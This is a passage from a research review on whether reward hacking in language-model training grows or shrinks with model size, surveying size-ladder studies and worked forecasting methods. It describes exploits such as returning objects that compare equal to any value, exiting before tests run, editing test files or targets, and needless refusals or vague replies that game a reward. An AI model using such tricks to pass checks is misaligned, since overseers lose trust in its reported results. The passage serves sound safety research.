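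Solution density may be a more practical starting point. A researcher could add noise to a pretrained model many times and count how often the proxy reward rises without the gold reward, and how often both rise. The ratio of these counts would compare exploits with honest improvements at the same noise level, so some of the effects of model size would cancel out. The main obstacle is the number of samples that small models may need. If one noisy copy in 10,000 exploits the grader, finding one with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 copies, and each copy has to attempt a set of tasks. Gan and Isola found that improved copies are rarest around small models, so these models may need the most samples, even though testing each copy takes the least compute.

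## Training the same exploit at several model sizes

A more direct approach than measuring volumes is a size ladder, which means training models of several sizes on the same exploitable task and comparing how much they exploit it. Ideally, the models differ only in their number of parameters and come from one family, a series that one developer trained in a similar way. Published size ladders differ even in the direction of the effect. Hacking stays about the same across sizes in one, rises with size in another and falls in a third. In a fourth, a treatment that usually reduced hacking in smaller models increased it in the largest ones.

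### The early view that stronger agents hack more

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made the best-known early case that reward hacking grows with capability. They trained small networks from scratch to control traffic, set pandemic restrictions, give insulin and play the Atari game Riverraid. They used nine proxy rewards that differed from the true goal, and varied the number of parameters by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand. With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned less true reward. In four of those five cases, the drop was sudden and came with a change in behaviour, which they called a phase transition.

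In one traffic task, the goal was a short average commute, but the proxy was high average speed. Smaller networks let their car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so traffic on the highway stayed fast but the car's passengers never arrived. Pan and colleagues expected hacking to become more pronounced as developers used more resources, unless the developers took countermeasures.

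Even then, the direction of the effect depended on the task. One Riverraid proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose with network size.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model (a model that scores outputs) with 6 billion parameters to provide the gold reward, and trained smaller reward models on its judgments to serve as proxies. As they optimised a language model, the policy, against a proxy, the gold reward first rose and then fell. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached this turning point after drifting about equally far from their starting points, although one might expect the larger policy to reach it sooner. The gap between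 proxy and gold reward was also almost the same for both. The size of the proxy reward model mattered more, since larger proxies allowed the policy to reach a higher gold reward.

In 2022, there was evidence that larger policies often hack more, and also evidence that policy size hardly matters. Later experiments across several model sizes have added evidence that larger policies can hack less.

### A flat trend with graded checklists

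In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. The reward came from rubrics, checklists of what a good answer to each question should contain. GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak grader, decided which items an answer satisfied. A panel of three frontier models applied the same rubrics to produce the gold reward.

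Every 25 steps, the researchers took the items for which the policy had just begun to get credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. This share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at every model size. Each size had only one run, partly because of cost. The largest model needed 32 H100 chips for about four days, roughly five times the computing time of the smallest.

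The trend is flat only for new credit. A similar share of each model's latest gains was undeserved, but the larger models had less undeserved credit in total, because all three models ended with similar scores from GPT-4o-mini while the panel scored the larger ones higher. The panel's score peaked at step 250 for the smallest model, step 200 for the middle one and step 400, the last checkpoint, for the largest.

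The choice of grader mattered much more than the policy's size. When the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter policy with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the share of undeserved new credit stayed between 15% and 21% and didn't rise.

The grading errors may also explain why size made so little difference. The weak grader gave credit for answers that met only part of a requirement, implied a point without stating it, or merely covered the right topic. A policy of any size produces such answers without having to discover a trick.

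### A rising trend with coding tests

In other environments, the model does have to discover a trick. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on competition programming problems. A program could pass the tests without solving the problem by returning an object that compares as equal to any value, exiting before the tests ran, or adding a file that changed the test report. The prompts mentioned none of these tricks. The researchers counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the training tests and less than 0.1 on the full tests.

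At the end of training, the hack rate was 8% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion. Beigi and colleagues describe this as a threshold, because substantial hacking appears only above the smallest size. (Their set-up also lists a 32-billion-parameter model, but they give no hack rate for it.)

Three measurements are too few to establish a threshold, and these three fit a steady rise equally well. The rate rose by 40 points from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which is 2.2 doublings, or 18 points per doubling. It rose by another 17 points in the single doubling from 7 to 14 billion. On a logarithmic scale of model size, the three rates lie almost exactly on a straight line.

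The low rate at 1.5 billion parameters may also reflect when training stopped. Every model had the same training budget. In the main run at 14 billion parameters, sustained hacking began only at about step 164 and rose over about the last 60 steps. A smaller model that learned the same exploits slightly more slowly would have shown almost no hacking by the end, like a run of recipe C stopped at step 500.

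Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, may be another confounder. The 7-billion-parameter result matches figures elsewhere in the paper for a base model, which has had no such tuning, while the 14-billion-parameter result matches the main run, which used an instruction-tuned model. If the results do come from these two models, part of the rise from 48% to 65% could be due to the tuning.

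The researchers also tested how well the trained models understood the exploits, by showing each model a fixed set of hacks and asking whether each solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. The smallest model gave clear answers to all three questions for 10% of the hacks, compared with 62% and 78% for the two larger models. This fits the idea that larger models are better at finding exploits. But the models were tested at the end of training, when the larger ones had already practised hacking, so the results don't show how much they understood at the start.

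### A falling trend with questions about images

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four sizes of Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts images as well as text. The models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. A much larger model judged whether each response was a hack, such as a needless refusal or a generic reply that ignored the image. The table shows the share of responses it judged to be hacks after training with each of three rewards.

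| Reward | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only whether the model refuses | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Also compares words with a reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Also checks for words that describe the image | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

The rate falls with each increase in model size under every reward, but under the first reward nearly all of the decline comes before 8 billion parameters. The test set had only 320 questions, so rates near 19% have a margin of error of about 4 points, and the rates at the last two sizes are indistinguishable. The researchers also trained the 2-billion-parameter model slightly differently, using 4-bit weights in its initial fine-tuning. They don't state how many runs they did at each size.

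The numbers in the first reward suggest why smaller models refused too often. On a risky question, refusing earns 3 points and answering loses 3. On a harmless question, answering earns 1.5 and refusing loses 1.5. If a model thinks that a question is risky with probability $r$, the expected reward for refusing is

$$3r-1.5(1-r)=4.5r-1.5,$$

and the expected reward for answering is the same number with the opposite sign. Refusing therefore pays whenever $r$ is above one third. In the training set, 36% of the questions were risky. A model that couldn't tell risky questions from harmless ones would earn slightly more by refusing all of them, while a model that could tell them apart would earn much more by answering the harmless ones. Refusing is easy at any size, so the main thing that improves with size here is probably the ability to avoid needing it.

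The same reward also explains why hacking didn't disappear. The reward doesn't depend on what an answer says, and it deducts 0.01 points per word, so a vague ten-word reply to a harmless question earns 0.9 points more than a helpful 100-word reply. That incentive remains however skilled the model is. Even at 32 billion parameters, the judge scored the trained model's response below the response from before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of comparisons.

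Yao and colleagues also tested a more extreme reward at the three smaller sizes. It gave 5 points for one exact sentence of refusal, 1 point for other replies containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, with a deduction for long replies. With this reward, how the hack rate changed with model size depended on the training algorithm. With GRPO, the rate stayed between 48% and 53%. With RLOO, which compares each output's reward with the average of the others in its group, it stayed at 67–68%. With DAPO, a modified version of GRPO, it fell from 67.2% to 48.5% and then 45.5%. DAPO was about as bad as RLOO at 2 billion parameters but had the lowest rate of the three at 8 billion, so a developer who chose an algorithm based on the 2-billion-parameter results would have rejected the one that did best at 8 billion.

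### A treatment whose effect reversed

Developers also test countermeasures on small models, and these may not carry over to larger models either. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied methods that make a model agree with itself. They first fine-tuned open models on examples of reward hacking. Each model then answered new prompts, and one of five methods selected or revised its answers, for example by choosing the answer the model gave the highest probability. They then fine-tuned the model on the resulting answers.

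Training models to be consistent reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. At 70 billion parameters, it reduced hacking in none of ten runs, and the hack rate rose by an average of 23 percentage points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models carry out exploits more coherently, so the training strengthens the exploits instead of disrupting them.

None of the ten runs improved, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they came from only two starting models, a base model and its instruction-tuned version, with one run per method. If the runs were independent and each had the 42% chance of not improving seen in smaller models, ten failures would be extremely unlikely. But if the starting model entirely determined the outcome, there would be only two independent results, and both would be failures 18% of the time.

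The researchers also trained the 70-billion-parameter models for 20 passes through the data, compared with three for the smaller models, and at half the learning rate. The extra passes could have strengthened the hacking, although the same settings reduced another kind of misbehaviour in all ten runs. The researchers call these results exploratory. The experiment used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, so it shows how an existing habit of hacking responds to further training, not how reinforcement learning finds an exploit.

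### How much the ladders can show

| Study | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Measure | Runs per size | Result as size increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 7, 14, 32 | Share of new rubric credit that the panel rejects | 1 | Flat: rises from about 39% by about 25 points at each size |
| Beigi and colleagues | 1.5, 7, 14 | Share of solutions that pass the training tests but fail the full tests | Not stated | Rising: 8%, 48%, 65% |
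| Yao and colleagues | 2, 4, 8, 32 | Share of responses judged to be hacks, first reward | Not stated | Falling: 42.6%, 33.2%, 19.1%, 18.3% |
| Africa and Mani | 7–20, 70 | Change in hacking after consistency training | 5 seeds per model and method at 7–20; 1 at 70 | Reversed: hacking falls in 58% of runs, then in 0 of 10 |

None of these studies measures the share of runs at each model size that learn the exploit. With only one run per size, chance alone can produce a trend. Suppose half of all runs learn the exploit regardless of model size, and a researcher trains one model at each of three sizes. The eight possible results are equally likely. In two of them, models appear to hack only above a certain size, and in another two, only below a certain size. Half of such experiments would therefore show a clean trend even though size has no effect.

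This problem is most serious for exploits that either take over a run or never start, as in the LeetCode experiments. It is probably less serious for the rubric ladder, where the measure averages many small grading errors and the three curves are very similar. The ladder for image questions shows a decline under each of three rewards, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The rising trend in coding is based on the fewest results.

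Even if every trend is real, the ladders needn't contradict each other, since they use different tasks, exploits and measures.

### Two abilities that grow with size

Much of the disagreement may arise because larger models are usually better both at finding an exploit and at doing the task honestly, as the LeetCode experiments suggested. If so, hacking should increase with size when finding the exploit is harder than doing the task honestly, and decrease when it is easier.

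The formula for GRPO's push towards an exploit makes this more precise. If the grader always accepts the exploit, the initial push is proportional to

$$p\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}},$$

where $p$ is the propensity and $q$ is the share of all rollouts that the grader accepts. If the grader accepts only exploits and honest solutions, $q$ is the sum of $p$ and the honest success rate. The next table applies the formula to three invented tasks, with the push multiplied by 1,000.

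| Task | Small model: propensity / honest success | Large model: propensity / honest success | Push, small model | Push, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure exploit, very hard problems | 0.01% / 2% | 0.5% / 5% | 0.7 | 21 |
| Obvious exploit, problems that become easy | 2% / 10% | 2% / 80% | 54 | 9.4 |
| Both abilities improve moderately | 0.5% / 20% | 1% / 50% | 9.8 | 9.8 |

The push grows thirtyfold in the first case, falls by more than 80% in the second and stays the same in the third, so the same training algorithm can produce all three trends.

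The first two cases resemble real ladders. In the coding study, the problems were hard and the models had to think of unusual code that no prompt mentioned. In the image study, every model could refuse, but larger ones were presumably better at judging when refusal was unnecessary. The rubric study fits the explanation less well. Its exploits were easy at every size and larger models did the task better, so exploitation should have declined with size. Total undeserved credit did decline, but the study's main measure stayed flat.

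As in Prime Intellect's experiments, skill at the task offers little protection against an exploit that earns more than an honest solution. Under the extreme reward in the image study, only one sentence earned full marks, and the hack rate hardly changed with model size under GRPO or RLOO. It declined under DAPO, which doesn't fit this account. In the coding study, the reward was the fraction of training tests passed, so an exploit that passed all of them earned more than an honest program that passed half. The 14-billion-parameter model's score on the full tests rose to 0.49 near step 100, but the model still switched to the exploit, and its score fell to 0.12 as hacking spread.

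### Tests of the explanation

An explanation with two opposing forces can fit almost any trend after the fact. A better test is to change one of the forces and see whether hacking changes as predicted.

Making the honest task easier reduced hacking in the experiments on LeetCode problems and on flawed judges, but each experiment used a single model size. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute made the opposite change at several sizes. They were reproducing an Anthropic experiment with open models, using Olmo 3 at 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS at 20 and 120 billion. They switched to a harder set of programming problems and kept mainly those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 couldn't solve, which left it with a success rate of about 5%. Hacking became more consistent, especially in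 the more capable models. The explanation predicts this, because the stronger models could have solved more of the easier problems honestly. But the researchers describe the change as one of the improvements they made while developing their set-up, not as a controlled comparison.

They also made the exploits easy to find by describing three of them in the prompt, similar to those in the coding study above, and telling the models not to use them. All four models learned to hack at most of the settings tried, although the researchers had trouble getting consistent results from the largest model. Even the 7-billion-parameter model had no trouble using an exploit once the prompt described it, which supports the idea that the obstacle for small models is finding the exploit.

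*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examines both forces more closely. Its task is a number game in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and can edit either. The researchers can check each solution exactly against the original problem, so they know whether each passing solution is honest.

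Only two of eight models learned to hack when trained directly with reinforcement learning. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ended up hacking in about 60% of its attempts by changing the target to a number it could reach. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family, didn't learn to hack and got better at the game instead. In this pair, the smaller model hacked because it couldn't do the task well enough, as the explanation would predict.

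The trend reversed when Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which were hacks, before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a hack rate of 96% and Qwen3-8B reached a similar rate, while the smaller Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

This reversal is harder to explain. The examples made the exploit available to every model, which should have removed the larger models' advantage in finding it. The 7-billion-parameter model was also able to improve without the exploit. After fine-tuning, all the models' hack rates were still close to zero, so the larger models didn't start with an obvious lead. They may have been more likely to hack by a margin too small to see on the charts, or they may have needed fewer rewards before hacking went from rare to common. The formula for the initial push leaves out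 the second possibility, because it assumes that models of every size respond equally strongly to the same push.

A proper test would train models of each size on both easy and hard problems, and vary how hard the exploits are to find. If the explanation is right, hacking should rise with model size on hard problems with hard-to-find exploits and fall on problems that larger models can solve, even with the same set of models and the same algorithm. None of these studies varied both kinds of difficulty across several model sizes.

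### When model family matters more than size

Models that are similarly able to find an exploit can also vary widely in how inclined they are to use it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters produced hacking very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked for it. The researchers therefore fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 of the exploit types and tested them on the other 13.

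Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B were equally able to hack, each finding about 35% of the exploits when asked to look for them. When not asked, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. Comparing the two only by size could lead someone to conclude wrongly that larger models hack less.

GPT-OSS seemed much less inclined to hack in experiments by Golechha and colleagues. In one version, the models learned about the exploits only from roughly 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented blog posts and research papers, with no hints in the prompts. Both sizes of Olmo then learned to hack during reinforcement learning, while both sizes of GPT-OSS did not, with two seeds for each model. Within each family, a four- to sixfold difference in size didn't change the outcome. When the researchers accidentally left hints in the prompts too, all four models learned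 to hack.

This difference may come from the training each family had already received. The researchers started with versions of Olmo that had not yet gone through post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, whereas GPT-OSS had already gone through OpenAI's post-training. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of model family from the effect of training stage. How a model learns about an exploit also seems to matter, since GPT-OSS readily generalised from worked examples in EleutherAI's test but not from documents in this one.

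In the number game, hack rates again differed widely between model families at similar sizes. After the same fine-tuning on data with 1.2% hacks, Llama3.1-8B had a hack rate near zero, while the Qwen models of about the same size hacked most of the time. The smaller Llama3.2-3B also stayed below 20% after that fine-tuning, but it reached about 80% when hacks made up 5% or more of a set of 2,000 examples. The 5% set contained 100 hacks, compared with almost 190 in the original data, so the share of hacks seems to have mattered more than their number.

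Hack rates don't always differ much between model families. Beigi and colleagues found rates between 45% and 50% in base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, OLMo and Llama 3 families. These models had not gone through instruction tuning, so their similar rates are consistent with the idea that later training creates much of the difference between families. However, tuning didn't prevent hacking in this environment. The tuned Llama 3 model hacked in 48% of cases, and the other two tuned models hacked more often.

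Based on these results, a developer's choice of small model matters as much as the number of sizes tested. A smaller model from the target's own family, at the same stage of training, is probably better evidence about the target run than a model of the target's size from another family. Even within a family, developers often change the data and post-training from one size to the next, so an apparent effect of size may come from those changes.

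## Fitting a trend across model sizes and extending it

Suppose a developer avoids the main problems of the published size ladders by using small models from the target's family, all at the same stage of training, and running many seeds at each size. The developer can then fit a curve to the results and extend it to the target run. They have to choose a quantity to forecast, a measure of size and a type of curve, and each choice can change the forecast considerably.

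### What to put on the axes

The exploit-run share is the most direct quantity to forecast, but each run contributes only a yes or a no. The exploit rate uses every rollout, so it suits exploits that appear to some degree in every run, like the grading errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found at similar levels in all three of their model sizes. If an exploit dominates some runs and is absent from others, the average rate mixes the share of runs that exploit with the rate within those runs, and the two may change differently with size.

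*SimHack* forecasts onset, including for model sizes other than the one it learned from. Some runs never reach onset, and leaving them out makes exploits seem to arrive earlier than they do. The same problem arises in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), which measures how the effort of correcting a model changes with its size, because some models never reach a safety target. A censored regression solves this by treating a run that stays clean for all of its 400 steps as having an onset later than step 400.

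Model size can also be measured in several ways. The usual measure is the number of parameters, but many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Canale notes that the total and active counts can differ by a factor of ten or more. Training compute avoids this problem but combines model size with the amount of data. A capability score can place very different models on one axis. *SpecBench* (2026), a test of coding agents on long programming tasks, uses scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and finds that hacking decreases as the score rises. But an exam score can't exceed 100%, and a developer who uses one must also forecast the target model's score.

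Fitting a line through hack rates from unrelated models is unsafe whichever of these axes is used. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) declines to infer any effect of size from such comparisons. It cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, 13.9%. In a fit that included both models, this difference would count as either an effect of size or noise.

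### A worked forecast

Suppose a developer trains models at three sizes, with 20 seeds each, and 4, 7 and 11 runs respectively end in an exploit. The target model has 1 trillion parameters. A straight line fitted to the shares would soon pass 100%, so the usual choice is to fit a line to the log-odds, $\log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$, where $\theta$ is the exploit-run share.

| Parameters | Exploit runs | Share | Log-odds | Fourfold steps from 4 billion ($z$) |
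|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4 of 20 | 20% | −1.39 | −1 |
| 4 billion | 7 of 20 | 35% | −0.62 | 0 |
| 16 billion | 11 of 20 | 55% | 0.20 | 1 |
| 1 trillion (target) | – | – | – | 3.98 |

The model is

$$\log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}=a+bz.$$

Logistic regression finds the $a$ and $b$ that make the observed counts most probable. With these three sizes, that means the fitted counts must add up to 22, and the fitted count at 16 billion must exceed the one at 1 billion by 7. The solution is $a=-0.603$ and $b=0.796$, so each fourfold increase in size multiplies the odds of an exploit by about 2.2. At the target,

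$$-0.603+0.796\times3.98\approx2.57,\qquad \theta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2.57}}\approx93\%.$$

The regression also gives the variances of $a$ and $b$, 0.081 and 0.127, and their covariance, −0.018. The variance of the forecast log-odds is

$$0.081+3.98^2\times0.127+2\times3.98\times(-0.018)\approx1.95.$$

The standard error is therefore 1.40, and the 95% interval for the log-odds runs from −0.17 to 5.31, which corresponds to shares of 46% to 99.5%. The forecast for a single run should average over this uncertainty. That average is about 87%, because the share can't rise far above 93% but could be much lower.

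Nearly all the variance comes from the slope. An appendix by Lourie and colleagues gives the standard formula for how an error at one size carries over to the forecast. For an ordinary straight line through $K$ sizes, an error at size $z_j$ changes the forecast at $z_*$ by that error times

$$h_j=\frac1K+\frac{(z_*-\bar z)(z_j-\bar z)}{\sum_k(z_k-\bar z)^2}.$$

Here the multipliers are −1.66, 0.33 and 2.32, so the forecast depends mostly on the smallest and largest models. If two more of the smallest models and two fewer of the largest had ended in an exploit, a change to four of the 60 results, the forecast would have been 68% instead of 93%.

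Tripling the number of seeds at every size would narrow the interval to roughly 72–98%. Adding 20 runs at 64 billion parameters would narrow it by about as much, if they fell on the line. If the compute for a run is proportional to the number of parameters, the extra seeds would take as much compute as 840 runs of the smallest model, and the larger runs as much as 1,280. The larger runs would still be worth considering, because they would also show whether the line continues.

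The interval covers only chance differences between seeds, not anything else that moves one size off the line, such as a different data mixture. Three sizes are too few to estimate that scatter. Canale gives a formula for the precision of a fitted slope when the sizes are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. With five sizes spanning a factor of 100, the 95% interval extends 0.87σ on each side of the fitted slope, where σ is the typical scatter around the line. With three sizes spanning a factor of 16, it extends 6.5σ, mainly because a line through three points leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating σ.

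The prediction also depends on how model size is measured. If the target were a mixture of experts with 1 trillion total parameters but only 50 billion active per token, and the active count were the right measure, the same line would give 70%.

### Different curves through the same counts

The log-odds line is only one of many curves that fit these 60 runs. The next table compares it with three others.

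| Curve | Fitted exploit runs at the three sizes | Share at 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Line in log-odds | 4.0, 7.1, 11.0 | 93% |
| The same kind of line, with a ceiling of 70% | 3.8, 7.4, 10.8 | 69% |
| No exploit runs below 0.4 billion parameters; above that, the share of clean runs falls as a power law | 3.6, 7.7, 10.8 | 80% |
| Power law in the exploit-run share | 4.1, 6.8, 11.2 | 253% |

The power law fits the three sizes well but passes 100% at about 78 billion parameters. Canale makes the same point about counts of successful attacks, which can't keep following a power law because they can't exceed the number of attempts. Power laws suit quantities without an upper limit, such as exposure or the onset step.

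The other three curves all give possible answers, and the data can't distinguish between them. A ceiling is plausible if some share of runs always collapses, or if honest solutions win whenever they get an early lead. Trends that fall with size can also level off. Hacking fell with size across the models Yao and colleagues tested but didn't disappear, whereas a falling log-odds line would eventually bring the hacking rate close to zero.

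Lourie and colleagues ran into this problem even with hundreds of runs and a much more predictable quantity, pretraining loss. They compared two transformer designs that place the normalisation layers differently. The design that was worse at every size tested appeared to overtake the other at some larger size when each had its own estimate of the lowest achievable loss, but not when they shared one estimate.

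### Runs that fall into two clusters

Using any of these curves means assuming that the share changes smoothly with model size, at least above some minimum. The most detailed evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who trained small transformers from scratch with 200 or 250 seeds at each size. In one task, they trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They varied the number of layers and, separately, the width of each layer.

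At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly couldn't. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success. But the share of runs with an accuracy above 20% mostly rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. A researcher who trained one model per size would probably have seen a sudden breakthrough, at a size that depended partly on the seed. The researchers also tested a second task, counting from one number to another, and picked out two seeds to compare. With the same data and settings, the results jumped for one seed and rose almost in a straight line for the other.

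The two clusters also appeared in a continuous measure of error, so they were not just a product of scoring answers as right or wrong. By contrast, the training loss of 80 small language models formed a single smooth cluster. The long record of predicting pretraining loss therefore gives little reason to expect that one run per model size is enough to predict exploits.

These results support fitting the share of runs instead of individual outcomes. However, the share did not always change smoothly with model size. Highly successful runs at addition appeared abruptly once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer (a head is one of the parallel units that let a model combine information from different positions). On the counting task, one-layer models of any width never succeeded on sequences longer than those they had trained on, even though they were almost perfect at the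 trained lengths.

The worked forecast would fail if there were a minimum size of this kind. If every run below the minimum is clean, the log-odds are minus infinity and there is no slope to extend. If the counts are 0, 0 and 3, the best-fitting line is infinitely steep and forecasts an exploit with probability 1 at every larger size. If the minimum lies between the largest small model and the target, even thousands of clean runs on the small models would provide no information about the minimum.

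The share of successful runs can also change direction as models grow. On the counting task, average accuracy first fell and then rose as models became wider. The successful runs kept improving throughout, but fewer runs succeeded over part of the range. A trend fitted to three sizes from the part where accuracy fell would have produced a confident but wrong forecast that it would keep falling.

Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues is a closer parallel to reward hacking. They trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, and the shortcut moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. Both rules give the right answer on every training example, so a separate test is needed to tell which one a model learned. Similarly, an honest solution and an exploit can earn the same proxy reward.

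With three layers, the 80 runs formed one cluster around 70% on that test, so most models followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%, so individual models were more consistent but differed more from one another. If exploits behave the same way, small models could resemble recipe A from the first section, in which every run exploits half the time, while large models resemble recipe B, in which half the runs always exploit. A fit to the average exploit rate would not show this change.

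Larger models don't always vary more from run to run. The researchers also replaced the last layers of pretrained Qwen2.5 models with random weights and retrained them 80 times on data that was 10% multiple-choice questions. Some of the 0.5-billion-parameter runs learned the answer format and others didn't, whereas all the 1.5-billion-parameter runs learned it. All these experiments used supervised training and varied some or all of the initial weights, so they show that such patterns can occur, but not which one to expect in reinforcement learning runs that start from the same weights.

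### When several kinds of exploit add up

A curve can also bend because it combines several exploits. Total exposure, for instance, is the sum of the exposures of all the exploits in an environment. Suppose each one grows as a power of model size $N$:

$$F(N)=\sum_r a_rN^{\alpha_r}.$$

On a graph with logarithmic axes, the slope at size $N$ is the average of the exponents, weighted by each exploit's current share of the total:

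$$\alpha_{\text{eff}}(N)=\sum_r w_r\alpha_r,\qquad w_r=\frac{a_rN^{\alpha_r}}{F(N)}.$$

As models grow, the fastest-growing exploits make up more of the total. Each weight changes at the rate $w_r(\alpha_r-\alpha_{\text{eff}})$, which gives the result that Canale proves:

$$\frac{d\alpha_{\text{eff}}}{d\ln N}=\sum_r w_r(\alpha_r-\alpha_{\text{eff}})^2=\operatorname{Var}_w(\alpha)\ge0.$$

The slope therefore rises with size unless all the exponents are equal. A single power law fitted to small models underestimates both the slope and the total at every larger size.

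For example, let the total be $10N^{0.2}+N^{0.8}$, with $N$ in billions of parameters. At 1 billion, the faster-growing exploit contributes an eleventh of the total. A power law fitted at 1, 4 and 16 billion has an exponent of 0.32 and predicts a total of 98 at 1 trillion. The true total there is 291, and the faster-growing exploit contributes 86% of it.

The error is larger if the detector misses the fastest-growing exploits, because the fit then leaves them out. But the proof assumes that every component keeps growing or shrinking at its own fixed rate. If some exploits level off, or vanish once larger models solve the task as intended, the fit can overestimate instead. The result also doesn't apply directly to the exploit-run share, because that share can't exceed 100%.

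Canale looked for this upward bend in a pilot on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It measured how much additional training each model needed before an unwanted behaviour fell below a target rate. Reward hacking was not one of the behaviours, so the pilot tests the fitting method more than the forecast. The table gives the exponent relating required compute to model size, with and without models below 7 billion parameters in the fit.

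| Behaviour | Exponent, all sizes | Exponent, 7 billion and above |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | 0.63 |
| Risky stated preferences, such as seeking power | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Agreeing with the user, one seed at 72 billion | 0.89 | 1.22 |
| Agreeing with the user, three seeds at 72 billion | 0.83 | 0.93 |

The exponents are higher for the larger models, as the theory predicts. For risky preferences, a curved fit puts the slope at 72 billion parameters near 0.99, about twice the overall exponent. Between 72 billion and 1 trillion parameters, that difference would nearly quadruple the required compute. The evidence is weak, though, because the comparisons between size ranges in Canale were not planned in advance and their intervals are wide, such as 0.07 to 1.19 for false answers from 7 billion parameters up. Part of the bend may also come from the smallest model, which lost general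 ability during the corrections and met the targets for false answers and risky preferences in only one of six runs.

One unusual run can look like this effect, as it did in the results for agreeing with the user. With a single seed at 72 billion parameters, the required compute seemed to rise steeply at the top of the range, with a slope of 4.1 between the last two sizes. Canale ran two more seeds at that size. Both reached the target after 128 to 256 examples, about as quickly as the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the apparent rise mostly disappeared. The largest size usually has the fewest runs because it costs the most, but it also affects the forecast the most.

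### Small models are harder to tune

Small models can also mislead because their results depend more on training settings. Lourie and colleagues tried hundreds of random combinations of settings, such as learning rate and batch size, and measured how many came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. The share was 7.9% for models with 4 million parameters and 28.1% for models with 134 million. A researcher who tries four random combinations would therefore find at least one this good about 28% of the time at the smaller size and 73% at the larger.

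The number of settings that matter independently, which largely determines how much searching is necessary, also fell as models grew, eventually to one. By the researchers' calculation, 14 random trials with one such setting get as close to the best loss as 100 trials with two or 858 with three. But as models shrink, the compute needed for each run falls much faster than the difficulty of searching rises. One run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million, if data grows in proportion to model size.

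Poor tuning of the smallest models can create a false trend in exploits. In the worked example, suppose that a badly chosen learning rate made the smallest models learn slowly, and that with a better rate, 7 of their runs would have ended in an exploit instead of 4. The correct line would be flatter, and the forecast would be 79% instead of 93%. More seeds wouldn't reveal the error, because every run at that size would use the same bad setting.

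Lourie and colleagues studied pretraining, where "well tuned" clearly means having the lowest loss. In reinforcement learning on a flawed grader, tuning for proxy reward may select the settings that find the exploit most reliably, while tuning for gold reward may select settings that avoid it. Either choice would change the share that the researcher wants to measure. A reasonable rule is to tune every size by the measure the developer will use for the target run, which will be the proxy reward if the developer can see nothing else.

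### Getting a signal from models that score zero

Small models all score near zero on many capabilities, which poses the same problem as a rare exploit. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by giving the models partial help. It varies the amount of help, measures how accuracy changes with help and model size, and forecasts how a large model will do without help.

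They tested three kinds of hint. One shows the model the beginning of a worked solution, and another shows the whole solution with some words hidden. The third, logit mixing, combines the model's scores for each possible next token with those of a stronger "teacher" model. A number $H$ sets the amount of help, with $H=0$ for the original test. If $C$ is the logarithm of training compute, they fit

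$$\text{accuracy}=\max\big(F,\;L+(U-L)\,\sigma(\beta_1C+\beta_2H+\beta_3)\big),$$

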